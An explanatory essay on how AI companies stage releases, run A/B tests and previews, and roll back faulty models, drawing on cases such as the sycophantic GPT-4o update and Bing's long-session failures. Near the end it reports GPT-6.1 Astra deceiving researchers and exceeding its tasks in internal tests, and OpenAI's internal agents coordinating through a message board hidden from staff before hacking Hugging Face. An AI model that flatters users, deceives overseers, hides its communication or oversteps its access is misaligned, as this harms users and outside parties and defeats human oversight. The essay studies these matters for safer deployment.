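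Preview users may not receive the same product as everyone else. Google first gave its Gemini 4 Argon model to trusted cybersecurity specialists without the usual restrictions on cyber tasks, according to *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (Zorz, 2026). Their use could reveal a lot about the model's abilities, but it could not show whether those restrictions work. Paying developers and Google AI Ultra subscribers were to get the model next, according to *Google Begins Phased Rollout Of Gemini 4 Argon, Starting With Cyber Defenders* (Kanchwala, 2026).

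The last trial of an ordinary ChatGPT update before release is an A/B test on a small number of users. OpenAI randomly assigns users to the new or old version, so that the two groups are otherwise alike. It then compares how often users give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, which of two answers they prefer, and how they use the product.

The company then extends the update to everyone and watches for problems. OpenAI rolled out the April 2025 GPT-4o update over two days and monitored it for another two before deciding to withdraw it. Google (2026) allowed up to 15 days for a July update to its Gemini test program for office customers to appear everywhere, even though the update was mostly a name change.

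### Why a bad answer is harder to detect than a crash

An AI model can give dangerous medical advice in fluent prose and at normal speed, without returning the kind of error code that a monitoring program can count when a server fails.

Suppose 12 million people, 1 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users, each have one conversation with a new version, and one conversation in 10,000 contains bad medical advice. To find those 1,200 conversations, the company needs a program that checks answers for such advice. If the program also wrongly flags one sound conversation in 1,000, it will flag about 13,200 in total, most of them false alarms. In a control group of the same size, using an old version without the fault, it would flag about 12,000. Chance would rarely create a gap of more than a few hundred, so the company would know that the new version had a problem. The company could make this comparison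 only if someone had thought to check for bad medical advice.

General measures of satisfaction are a poor way to find defects, because people may like an answer that is wrong. Complaints are also hard to interpret. When users began reporting in March 2026 that Claude Code had got worse, Anthropic at first struggled to distinguish their reports from the normal variation in feedback.

A model's behaviour also depends on what people ask. Google notes that a service needs less canary traffic when its requests are alike, but requests to a chatbot vary widely. A flaw that appears only in conversations about tax law in Portuguese will stay hidden if the first users rarely have them. Such flaws are harder to find in more capable models, because people start giving them new kinds of work. OpenAI acknowledges that past conversations may then be a poor guide to future ones.

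Finally, a version may be replaced before anyone can trace a slow-onset defect to it. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, or one every ten weeks. If a model's manner gradually made some users more dependent on it over six months, those users would have used two or three versions by then. A company could keep a random group on one version for a year, but that group would miss a year's improvements.

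### What rollback can undo

Rolling back a model is quick compared with repairing aircraft. In April 2025, OpenAI took about 24 hours to return ChatGPT's users to the earlier GPT-4o, because it wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new faults. The night before, it had reduced the problem by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions it adds to each conversation. Google describes a faster method for ordinary software, in which engineers keep a complete copy of the old version ready and redirect traffic to it. This takes twice as many machines, which would be very expensive for a large AI model.

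Restoring an older version of a model changes only future answers. Users may already have acted on bad advice or installed faulty code, and a model working as an agent may have sent emails or deleted files. CrowdStrike's customers had a similar problem, because a computer that keeps crashing as it starts has little chance to download a fix. It took until 29 July, ten days after the update, for about 99 percent of the company's Windows installations to be back online.

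Rollback also requires the company to control the computers that run the model. Some developers publish a model's weights so that anyone can download them and run the model privately. If the developer later finds a dangerous flaw, it can remove the download and offer a corrected version, but it can't delete existing copies or make people replace them. A regulator can ground a fleet of airliners because it knows who owns them, but nobody has a list of everyone who holds a copy of the weights.

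A developer that intends to publish a model's weights can still stage the release by first offering the model only through its own servers, where it can roll the model back. It cannot do that once the weights are public, so it needs much stronger evidence before publication than before the other steps.

### Is gradual release a test?

In 2019 OpenAI released four versions of its text generator GPT-2 one at a time because it feared that people would use it to produce deceptive text in bulk. It published the smallest in February and the largest in November, and looked for signs of misuse in between. The stages differed in the size of the model, not the number of users. OpenAI published the weights each time, so it could have stopped later releases but could not have withdrawn earlier ones.

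Developers have since extended the reasoning to models on their own servers. They argue that laboratory tests never fully match real use, so some flaws will appear only when people use the model, and it is better to find them while few people are exposed. Use can also change. In 2025, OpenAI said people had begun to ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had not seen as much a year earlier. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that limited, monitored use by its own staff had revealed unwanted behaviour in a model built to work alone for long periods. The company paused staff access, wrote new evaluations, strengthened the safeguards and then restored access.

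Critics can argue that a trial protects the public only if a bad result would stop the release, and companies have published few rules for when they would stop one. OpenAI announced its GPT-5.6 preview with a plan for general release "in the coming weeks" but did not say what results would delay it. In 2025 the company had promised to block launches over problems such as deception, even when A/B tests looked good, but it gave no thresholds. Anthropic has promised waiting periods and gradual rollouts for changes that might make Claude Code less capable, but has not said how long they will last.

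A rule for widening access can be useful even though it can't list every problem in advance. The FAA limits airliners to half the cycles that the test article has completed, without predicting where an airframe will crack. An AI company could similarly commit to a minimum number of monitored conversations, or a minimum time, before each wider step. The July pause shows that a company can stop without a published rule. But if it hasn't made such a commitment, outsiders can't tell whether it widened access because of the evidence or because of a launch date.

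The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary means of complying with the EU's AI Act. The code's safety chapter, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, lists staged access as one of eight examples of safety measures. A developer might admit only vetted users at first, widen access as monitoring results come in, or hold back the weights initially. The code does not require staged access, so a company that judged the risks acceptable could sign it and still release a model to everyone on the first day.

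Signatories must set their own criteria for acceptable risk, with a safety margin, and may proceed only if the model meets them. Otherwise they must restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary. Before release, they must also send the EU's AI Office a report that justifies the decision and describes foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. These conditions come close to a stopping rule. The regulator can use them to decide when to reconsider a release, but they don't specify how much evidence a company needs before the next step. The European Commission's power to enforce the underlying law, including by ordering recalls, was due to begin on 2 August 2026, according to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

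## What have previews and gradual rollouts of AI models caught and missed?

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, within five days of starting to release it. The update had done well in offline evaluations and an A/B test, but it was sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. OpenAI found that it also fuelled users' anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the problem.

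### How user ratings made GPT-4o flatter people

OpenAI shapes a model's manner partly through reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to a prompt, the company scores them with a set of reward signals, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users give ChatGPT's answers. This signal is often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people also tend to approve of answers that agree with them.

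The update combined this signal with other changes, including changes to the model's memory of users and its training data. Each change had looked beneficial when engineers tested it separately. In its early assessment, OpenAI said the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

Suppose, for example, that an honest answer scores 8 on the main signal and 5 in user ratings, while a flattering answer scores 6 and 9. Training favours the answer with the higher weighted average of the two scores.

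| Weight of user ratings | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 7.4 | 6.6 |
| 30% | 7.1 | 6.9 |
| 40% | 6.8 | 7.2 |

If two changes each add 10 percentage points to the weight of user ratings, the honest answer still wins when engineers test either change alone, but the flattering answer wins when they combine the two.

### Why the A/B test favoured the defect

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Engineers had made many candidate versions of ChatGPT, kept the handful that scored best on intelligence and safety, and tested these with some users. Four employees said that users preferred the answers of a version called HH internally and were more likely to return to it daily.

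The test probably measured those preferences correctly, but it could not serve as an independent check. OpenAI had also used people's approval to train the model, so the model was likely to do well on any test of approval.

Testing with more users would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong version. Suppose that 55 percent of people prefer the more flattering of two answers. With 100 comparisons, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points, so the result could easily look like a tie. The margin falls to 3 points with 1,000 comparisons and 0.3 with 100,000, making the preference for flattery clear.

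OpenAI needed a different test, one that measured sycophancy. For example, engineers could ask a model the same factual question with and without a user's mistaken opinion attached, and count how often the opinion changes the answer. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, but it did not require a sycophancy test before launch. Its competitor Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022.

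### The testers' warning and the launch

OpenAI's Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, tried HH and warned that it felt off. The team thought HH did too much to prolong conversations and praised users in exaggerated language.

Accounts differ on how specific this warning was. OpenAI says some testers worried about tone and style, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on tests. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team had created a chat channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never reached the formal review, but the decision to launch is harder to defend if the employees are right.

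When the testers' impressions conflicted with the favourable measurements, OpenAI's managers chose the measurements. Weighing a few people's unease against data from many users is hard. But waiting would only have delayed an improvement to a product that already worked, so even a modest chance that the testers were right justified a closer look.

OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April, and it reached all users on Friday. Some users complained immediately. One jokingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", and ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. By Sunday OpenAI had decided to withdraw the update, and it finished the rollback on 29 April.

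The general release revealed the problem so quickly partly because it reached so many people. If one user in 10,000 posts a complaint, a trial with 50,000 people produces five complaints, which are easy to overlook. A release to 500 million people produces 50,000 complaints, and users can see that others have noticed the same problem. The complaints also described what was wrong, which a thumbs-up count doesn't show.

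The rollback did not remove the defect entirely, because the version OpenAI restored, called GG and dating from late March, was also sycophantic. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too flattering. OpenAI kept GG because an older version would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding.

An A/B test against the previous version can easily miss a gradual drift toward flattery. If each of five updates makes flattering answers 10 percent more common, each comparison shows only a small change, but the fifth version flatters people 61 percent more often than the original. OpenAI could have seen the cumulative change by also comparing each candidate with a much older version.

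OpenAI had signs of trouble before HH. In March, Altman and other leaders received a surge of emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as nobody else had. OpenAI's investigators were then searching conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not for signs of distress. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. The count does not show how many crises any one version caused, and HH was in general use for only a few days.

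### What OpenAI did afterward

Besides promising to block launches over bad behaviour, OpenAI said it would give more weight to its expert testers and test for sycophancy before release. There is some evidence of improvement. GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, was less flattering and more willing to challenge delusions. In October a team from Stanford and the nonprofit Common Sense Media found it better than GPT-4o at recognising mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns that developed over long conversations.

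OpenAI also began looking for signs of distress in users. In a sample of conversations after GPT-5's release, it found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07 percent of users, equivalent to 560,000 people. This doesn't show that ChatGPT caused the symptoms. At that rate, a trial group of 10,000 would include only about seven such people, and they might well give the model's responses a thumbs-up.

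OpenAI also changed its offline tests. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes most safety evaluations as too narrow and unlike real use. It presents OpenAI's alternative, which is to replay past conversations. The Decoder reported that the method correctly predicted error trends 92 percent of the time. Unlike the A/B test of HH, it does not depend on whether users liked the answers.

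OpenAI also promised an opt-in "alpha" phase, in which volunteers would try some models before launch and give direct feedback. These volunteers would not be typical users, but they could explain what bothered them. It is unclear whether OpenAI ever ran this phase. Its account of a later fault, in April 2026, mentions reports from employees and ordinary users but no alpha testers.

OpenAI still has a commercial reason to favour the behaviour that made HH popular. In August 2025, it said in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* that it did not measure success by time spent, but did track whether people returned daily, weekly or monthly. Two months later, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a goal of 5 percent more daily users by the end of the year. Yet an earlier study by OpenAI and MIT, which followed 981 people for a month, had found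 the worst mental and social outcomes among the heaviest users. This may be because lonely people use ChatGPT more, but the finding still makes frequent use a doubtful sign that a model is good for people.

### Long conversations with Bing in 2023

Two years earlier, Microsoft had missed a different fault in its laboratory and found it in a preview. It began studying GPT-4, the model behind its Bing search chatbot, in late summer 2022, and several rounds of red teaming followed, according to Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023). In February 2023 it opened the chatbot to people from a waiting list.

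During the preview, the chatbot compared an Associated Press reporter to Hitler and told a New York Times reporter that it loved him and that he did not love his wife. Microsoft vice president Yusuf Mehdi called these "literally a handful of examples" among a million testers, and said the company had not expected people to talk to the chatbot for hours about personal matters (GBH, 2023).

Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge*, a post about the first week of testing, reported that testers in more than 169 countries gave a thumbs-up to 71 percent of the answers they rated. Microsoft said the problems occurred in sessions of 15 or more questions. It suspected that long sessions confused the model about which question it was answering, and that the model sometimes copied the user's tone.

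The defect appeared only in long conversations, so no number of short ones would have revealed it. Average ratings were a poor guide to the defect because most ratings came from ordinary searches.

Microsoft soon limited users to 5 exchanges per session and 50 per day. In a second post, also called *The new Bing & Edge*, it said only about 1 percent of conversations had 50 or more messages. Even if that count includes Bing's replies, 50 messages would be about 25 questions, well past the point where the trouble began. A random sample of 300 real conversations would have had a 95 percent chance of including at least one with 50 or more messages.

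Microsoft argued that internal testing would not typically find such sessions and that the preview existed to find them. Thurrott's *Microsoft Fiddles with Bing AI Chat Limits Again* called this disingenuous. The preview worked in that Microsoft learned of the fault and limited it before general release. But testers could easily have held a few two-hour conversations beforehand. Nobody had, and a million people is a very large group to use for finding the fault. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, said this was not a responsible way to release a product that would reach so many people.

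Long conversations have remained a weak point. In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards could "degrade" in them. OpenAI's replay method may miss some of these failures, because the new model writes only the next answer in a conversation that an older model conducted. If a model leads people astray a little at each turn, a single answer may look harmless.

### Bugs that affected only some Claude users

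A model can also get worse when its weights stay the same. In August and September 2025, three faults in Anthropic's systems lowered the quality of some of Claude's answers. As far as Anthropic's accounts show, no trial group had tried the faulty systems before they affected ordinary customers.

InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) describes the faults:

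- Anthropic's systems sent some requests to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, this affected 16 percent of requests to the Sonnet 4 model.
- A wrong setting on servers with Google's TPU chips corrupted some answers from three models in late August and early September.
- A hidden bug in a compiler, the program that translates the model's code into instructions for a chip, affected the Haiku 3.5 model for almost two weeks.

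Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of chip, from Amazon, Google and Nvidia. A canary release on one kind gives little information about faults on another, just as San Onofre's Unit 2 was a poor guide to Unit 3. The faults also overlapped and produced different symptoms at different rates, so users' reports did not point to a single cause.

Averaging also made the problem harder to detect. Suppose 10 percent of answers are normally poor, and a bug raises this to 30 percent for 1 percent of requests. The overall rate rises only to 10.2 percent. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that change, engineers would need to grade about 350,000 answers from before the bug and as many from after it. If they knew which servers were affected, they could compare those with the others and would need only about 60 answers from each group.

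*Model output quality* (2025), from Anthropic's public incident log, dates the earliest of these faults from 5 August to 4 September. In it, Anthropic thanks users for reports that helped isolate the bugs. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports that the company admitted taking too long to notice them. Anthropic promised to use more sensitive evaluations and to run them in more places in its systems. Mike Hearn, a commenter on Hacker News, objected that it was relying too much on such evaluations and too little on simple automatic tests of each component.

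### Claude Code in spring 2026

Six months later, users of Claude Code again noticed problems before Anthropic understood them. Anthropic traced the complaints to three changes.

| Change in 2026 | Purpose | What went wrong | Time in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 March: less reasoning by default | Shorter waits | Users found the tool less intelligent | 34 days |
| 26 March: delete old reasoning from idle sessions | Faster, cheaper restarts | A bug kept deleting it, so Claude became forgetful and repetitive | 15 days |
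| 16 April: strict limits on the length of messages | Less wordy answers | Coding quality fell | 4 days |

Anthropic already knew from its tests that the March 4 change would slightly lower intelligence and make waits much shorter, but it misjudged whether its customers would prefer higher intelligence or shorter waits.

The deletion bug is a better example of an unrepresentative lead unit. It got through human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test, and use by Anthropic's own staff. It appeared only after a session had been idle for more than an hour, so a tester who worked without a break would not have seen it. Two unrelated experiments also made it hard to reproduce. One ran only inside the company. The other changed how the tool displayed its reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most sessions even when staff tested the public version. Engineers took more than a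 week to find and confirm the cause.

Anthropic tested the length limits for several weeks before introducing them and saw no decline. It later removed the instructions line by line and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3 percent drop. The earlier tests apparently ran long enough but covered too little.

By then, Fortune (2026) reported, a senior AI executive at the chipmaker AMD had called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks", and other customers had cancelled their subscriptions. Anthropic said the specific examples users sent in had made the repairs possible.

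### Goblins in OpenAI's models

OpenAI's staff caught a much less serious fault in early 2026, but too late to keep it out of the next model. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models began to use goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. After GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025, users complained that it was too familiar. A safety researcher who had seen the word "goblin" a few times asked colleagues to include it in their investigation, and they found that ChatGPT was using it 175 percent more often.

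The increase in mentions of goblins did not seem alarming until GPT-5.4, when staff and users noticed many more. Engineers then compared groups of users. Answers to people who had chosen ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality made up 2.5 percent of all answers but contained two-thirds of the goblin mentions, about 78 times the rate in other answers. A reward signal meant to encourage that personality had been giving higher scores to answers that mentioned such creatures. The habit then spread to other conversations, and engineers had reused some of the models' answers as training material, which probably reinforced it.

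OpenAI retired the personality in March and removed the reward signal, but GPT-5.5 was already in training. Employees noticed its goblins as soon as they tested it in Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, and added an instruction to suppress them there. Goblins still appeared more often across ChatGPT than they had with GPT-5.4. Like the F-35's builders, OpenAI had started on the next units before it understood the flaw in the earlier ones. This habit was mostly harmless, but a reward signal could spread a dangerous one in the same way.

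### The cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra

The clearest catch came in September 2026, when OpenAI cancelled a model before any customer had it. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, reports that the company had planned to launch the model in October and expected it to be much better at working without help. In internal tests, however, it tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks.

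In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) writes that OpenAI scrapped the model because it scored poorly on alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was more prone to deception than earlier ones. The company said it "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*.

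The cancellation is good evidence that OpenAI has kept its 2025 promise at least once. But waiting was easier because OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and still had a new model to sell. Jackson gives the company credit but argues that a private firm should not make such decisions alone.

Tests had already led OpenAI to slow the release of GPT-6 Astra because of a possible dangerous ability rather than a defect. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities and had expanded its safety testing.

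Keeping a model inside the company protects others only if somebody watches it. That same month, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's internal agents had worked together for months through a message board that staff didn't know about, and had then hacked another AI company, Hugging Face.

### Why there is no catch rate

These cases can't show what share of defects companies catch before a wide release. Customers notice a public failure and expect an explanation, but a company can fix a fault it finds in testing without telling anyone. If a company's tests stop 90 of 100 faulty updates, and it publishes accounts of 2 of those catches and 8 of the 10 misses, the catch rate among published cases will be 20 percent instead of 90. Defects that nobody has noticed would bias the rate upward, because they are misses that nobody has counted.

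A company could estimate how often its checks catch faults by rerunning them on known ones. Anthropic did this with one fault, the Claude Code deletion bug. It gave its automated reviewer the faulty code and the other code needed to understand it. The reviewer found the bug when running on the newer Opus 4.7 but missed it on Opus 4.6. One bug is far too few to establish a rate, but several hundred old ones would give a useful estimate for familiar kinds of fault.

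## Who should get a new AI model first?

Anthropic might have caught Claude Code's deletion bug sooner if more of the people trying the new version had taken breaks of more than an hour. A company therefore has to consider who its early users are as well as how many it needs.

The company also has to decide what early access is for. Some early users help it find defects in the model. Others get the model first because it could be dangerous if misused, and they need time to protect themselves. A random sample of customers is good for finding defects, but it would defeat the second purpose because it might include attackers.

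### What each group can reveal

| First users | Well placed to find | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Company staff | Obvious faults, an odd tone | Faults in work or languages that staff don't use |
| Safety testers | Dangerous abilities, ways around safeguards | Faults in everyday use |
| Security organizations | Abilities useful for attack or defence | Bad medical advice, emotional harm |
| Governments | Threats to national security | Gradual effects on ordinary users |
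| Paying enthusiasts | Faults in long or difficult tasks | Beginners' problems |
| Random sample of users | Common faults, at their true rates | Faults confined to small groups |
| Heavy users | Slow effects, faults in long conversations | Faults that make people give up early |

Staff are the easiest group to start with, because they can describe a fault precisely and the company can withdraw the model from them at once. OpenAI's employees noticed the goblins and the odd tone of the flattering GPT-4o update.

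Heavy users are the nearest equivalent to an airline's fleet leaders. Someone who talks to a chatbot for two hours a day uses it about as much in a month as someone who talks to it for ten minutes a day does in a year. But people who disliked the chatbot have already left this group, and whatever makes those who remain use it so much, such as loneliness, may also change how it affects them.

### Why volunteers are a poor sample

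Enthusiasts are also the most likely to join an opt-in trial, such as the alpha phase that OpenAI promised in 2025. Recruitment for an experiment on political persuasion shows how far volunteers can differ from everyone else. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) invited 4.97 million registered voters in three US states to use a new chatbot. Only 4,423 enrolled, fewer than one in a thousand, and 3,160 of them entered the main experiment after four weeks of practice.

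Republicans made up 26 percent of the people invited but 16 percent of those in the experiment. The share who had voted in 2022 rose from 46 percent of those invited to 61 percent of those in the experiment. Some of the bias arose before anyone volunteered. People aged 65 or over were 29 percent of registered voters but 18 percent of those invited, partly because fewer of them had an email address on file.

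Researchers can correct for party or age by giving more weight to the answers of underrepresented people, but not for traits nobody recorded, such as distrust of AI.

A company that knows something about its users can do better with stratified sampling. It divides them into groups, called strata, by traits that may affect how the model behaves, such as language, age and purpose. It then picks people at random from each group, and can give small groups more places than their share of users.

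Suppose that 1 percent of a chatbot's users write in Swahili, and that a new version would give one in 20 of them, and no one else, a dangerously wrong answer during a trial. The trial has room for 1,000 users. If the company advertises the trial in English, perhaps one volunteer in 5,000 will write in Swahili.

| How the company fills 1,000 places | Swahili writers expected | Chance that the defect appears |
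|---|---|---|
| Volunteers recruited in English | 0.2 | 1% |
| Random sample of all users | 10 | 39% |
| Stratified sample with 100 places for Swahili writers | 100 | 99% |

The volunteer group will probably contain no Swahili writers. The stratified sample should produce about five bad answers, enough for someone to notice that they are all in the same language. To estimate the overall rate, the company must correct for the extra places. Without this correction, five bad answers among 1,000 people would give a rate of 0.5 percent, but the true rate across all users is 0.05 percent.

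Stratified sampling works only if the company picks traits that matter, and it could easily have overlooked the length of people's breaks. Combining traits also quickly produces many groups. Twenty languages, five age bands and six purposes make 600, so a trial with 100 people in each needs 60,000 people. That is a small number for a service with a billion users, but by the rule of three, finding no defects in a group of 100 rules out only defect rates above 3 percent in that group.

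### The early-access programs of 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding software flaws, to about 50 organizations, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* describes this as giving defenders "a head start". The partners could fix their own software before attackers had a similar model.

Within about a month, the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their software, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic learned more about Mythos's reliability by using it to scan open-source programs. Reviewers, mostly from independent security firms, checked 1,752 flaws that the model had rated as serious. They found that 165 were not real and another 493 were less serious than rated.

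A head start gives defenders a lead margin, but that time can run out before they finish their repairs. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the maintainers of open-source software, who had patched 75. Some maintainers asked it to slow down. The security expert Bruce Schneier complained in his blog post *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was withholding the details. Anthropic has a sound reason to withhold them, since publishing an unpatched flaw would help attackers, but this means outsiders can't check the results for now.

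In June, Anthropic added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). For most partners, it estimated that a major attack could affect over 100 million people. It also predicted that many other developers would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. Choosing partners by the damage an attack could do makes sense for defence, but these partners use the model very differently from the public.

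The first users may also get a different product from the one the public gets, as with Gemini 4 Argon. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* explains that Mythos, which is open to vetted security teams and life scientists, is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2. Fable has extra safeguards for wider release, which Mythos users can't test.

The US executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), issued on 2 June, directed officials to design a voluntary framework through which developers could give the government a model up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. The public launch could come later still. Developers and officials would choose the partners together. The order covers models that the director of the National Security Agency selects using a classified test of their cyber abilities, and it explicitly does not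 authorize mandatory licensing. Government testers may therefore be good at judging whether a model can break into a power company's computers, but the order gives them no reason to test for flattery or bad medical advice.

OpenAI's preview of GPT-5.6 later that month combined the two aims. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices, citing security, had asked the company to start with a few government-approved partners. The US government had never before asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release. The preview also tested OpenAI's safeguards, but only through Codex and the API, the interface for software developers. The roughly 20 companies taking part could show whether the safeguards obstructed a security engineer, but not how they treated, for example, a nurse asking ChatGPT about an overdose.

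OpenAI said this kind of government process should not become the long-term default because it keeps the best tools from the people who need them, including cyber defenders. The government's role remains unclear. According to The Decoder, the Commerce Department approved the public launch after further tests. But a White House official told CNBC that the White House doesn't approve private companies' releases (ChinaTechNews republished the report as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026).

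CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that officials had finished the framework in August but had not published it. In October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) noted that outsiders still could not establish which models the framework covers. Outsiders also can't tell whether officials favour partners for their skill, importance or connections.

### How long should a company follow its first users?

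A crash may appear within minutes, but a change in someone's habits or opinions can take months to appear. Two experiments give an idea of how much time and how many people are needed.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) reports a joint OpenAI and MIT study that enrolled 2,539 people. Participants were to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. Only 981 people completed the study, about 109 for each of the nine combinations. The researchers excluded anyone who skipped three days in a row, so the results would leave out people who stopped because the chatbot upset them.

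After adjusting for time spent, people who talked to the chatbot by voice ended the month slightly less lonely and less dependent on it than those who typed. That advantage disappeared among the people who used it longest each day. A company that looked only at averages would have concluded that voice was better for everyone.

Even the heaviest user averaged less than 28 minutes a day, so the study can't show the effects of using a chatbot for several hours a day. It also had no comparison group without a chatbot, and Fang and colleagues warn that four weeks may be too short to reveal longer-term effects.

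Velez and colleagues in effect planted a slow-onset defect and tried to measure it. For eight weeks, they instructed their chatbot to argue against 1,422 participants' views on universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone, whenever the conversation offered a natural opening. The other participants used the same chatbot without that instruction. Openings were rare, so the chatbot raised the subject in only about 3.4 percent of conversations, and 40 percent of the people it was supposed to persuade never encountered it.

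By the end, opinions had moved by 0.034 standard deviations, a measure of how widely opinions vary. The standard error, which measures the uncertainty of that estimate, was 0.018. None of the seven weekly surveys during the experiment had detected an effect.

If the true effect is 0.034, an experiment of the same size has only about an even chance of detecting it by the usual 5 percent standard. For an 80 percent chance, the effect must be about 2.8 times the standard error. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of people, and 2,566 people answered the final survey, so the number needed is

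2,566 × (2.8 × 0.018 / 0.034)² ≈ 5,600

This relies on participants having given their opinions several times before the persuasion began, which let the researchers remove much of the variation between people. A company that surveyed two equal groups only at the end would need about 27,000 people. By comparison, one openly persuasive conversation moved opinions by 0.36 standard deviations, which a company could detect with about 240 people.

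For ChatGPT, 27,000 people are about 0.002 percent of weekly users, so the length of the trial is a bigger obstacle than its size. Eight weeks is more than four times as long as the GPT-5.6 preview. A company could instead release the model after a shorter trial and keep following its first users, leaving a random group on the old version for comparison. If the first users started eight weeks before everyone else and an effect became measurable after six months of use, most users would still be eight weeks short of six months.

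Some signs of a problem appear early, as a crack does before a part breaks. Participants whose chatbot had the hidden instruction rated it 0.13 standard deviations higher for trying to persuade them, almost four times the effect on their opinions. They were also less willing to keep using it, but the number of messages they sent did not detectably change, so a company that tracked only usage would have missed the problem. Velez and colleagues suggest that outsiders regularly audit chatbots' answers, which could reveal a change before it affects many people's opinions.

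### Who should bear the risk?

The people most likely to reveal a dangerous defect may also be the most likely to suffer from it. A chatbot that encourages delusions may seem eccentric to most people, but it could seriously harm someone close to a psychotic episode. Leaving such people out of a trial protects them for a few weeks. But the model, like trial fuel kept away from the hottest part of a reactor, is then not exposed to the hardest conditions until after general release.

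In both experiments, the researchers asked for informed consent. Velez and colleagues told participants that they might encounter persuasive information and set up instant alerts for unsafe conversations. Fang and colleagues gave details of mental health support after every survey and watched for extreme use. Such precautions make the results less accurate, because wary people decline and the rest may behave differently when they know researchers are watching. That loss of accuracy is acceptable in a trial that looks for psychological harm. For a small change in wording, a general notice and an easy way to opt out may be enough.

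It is fair to pay people who take a risk for others, but payment can keep them in a trial that is hurting them. Fang and colleagues paid $100 for completing the study, which gave a participant who was becoming lonelier a reason to continue. Velez and colleagues paid $4 for each week with at least ten conversations, so people who left kept what they had earned. Both arrangements encourage people to use the chatbot more than they otherwise might.

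A company can avoid these problems at first by having another AI model play the user. Engineers can simulate thousands of conversations with a person in distress and read the new model's replies without endangering anyone. But a simulated user can't become lonely or stop taking medication, so the test can reveal dangerous answers but not their effects on people.

Simulations can also misjudge how often something will happen. Before their experiment, Velez and colleagues replayed 100 real opening messages, and the chatbot raised basic income in 23 to 30 percent of its replies, depending on which side it argued. The rate in live use was far lower, perhaps partly because many of the replayed messages came from paid tasks, some of them about economics.

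Real people eventually have to try the model, and a random trial puts far fewer of them at risk than a full launch. In OpenAI's sample, 0.07 percent of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. At that rate, a random trial of 100,000 people would include about 70 such users, while a launch to 1.2 billion would reach 840,000. If a defect seriously harmed one in ten of these users, the trial would hurt 7 people and the launch 84,000.

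Without a trial, those seven people would have received the same model at launch, along with everyone else. This is the reply to critics who may object that the seven never agreed to be test subjects. Choosing them at random is also easier to defend than recruiting people because they are fragile. The argument holds only if the company watches closely enough to notice seven cases and is willing to cancel the launch because of them.

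User consent doesn't cover everyone a model can affect. An AI agent may send emails to strangers or break into another company's computers, as OpenAI's internal agents did at Hugging Face. The people affected never joined a trial, so the model's developer has to protect them by limiting what the model can reach.
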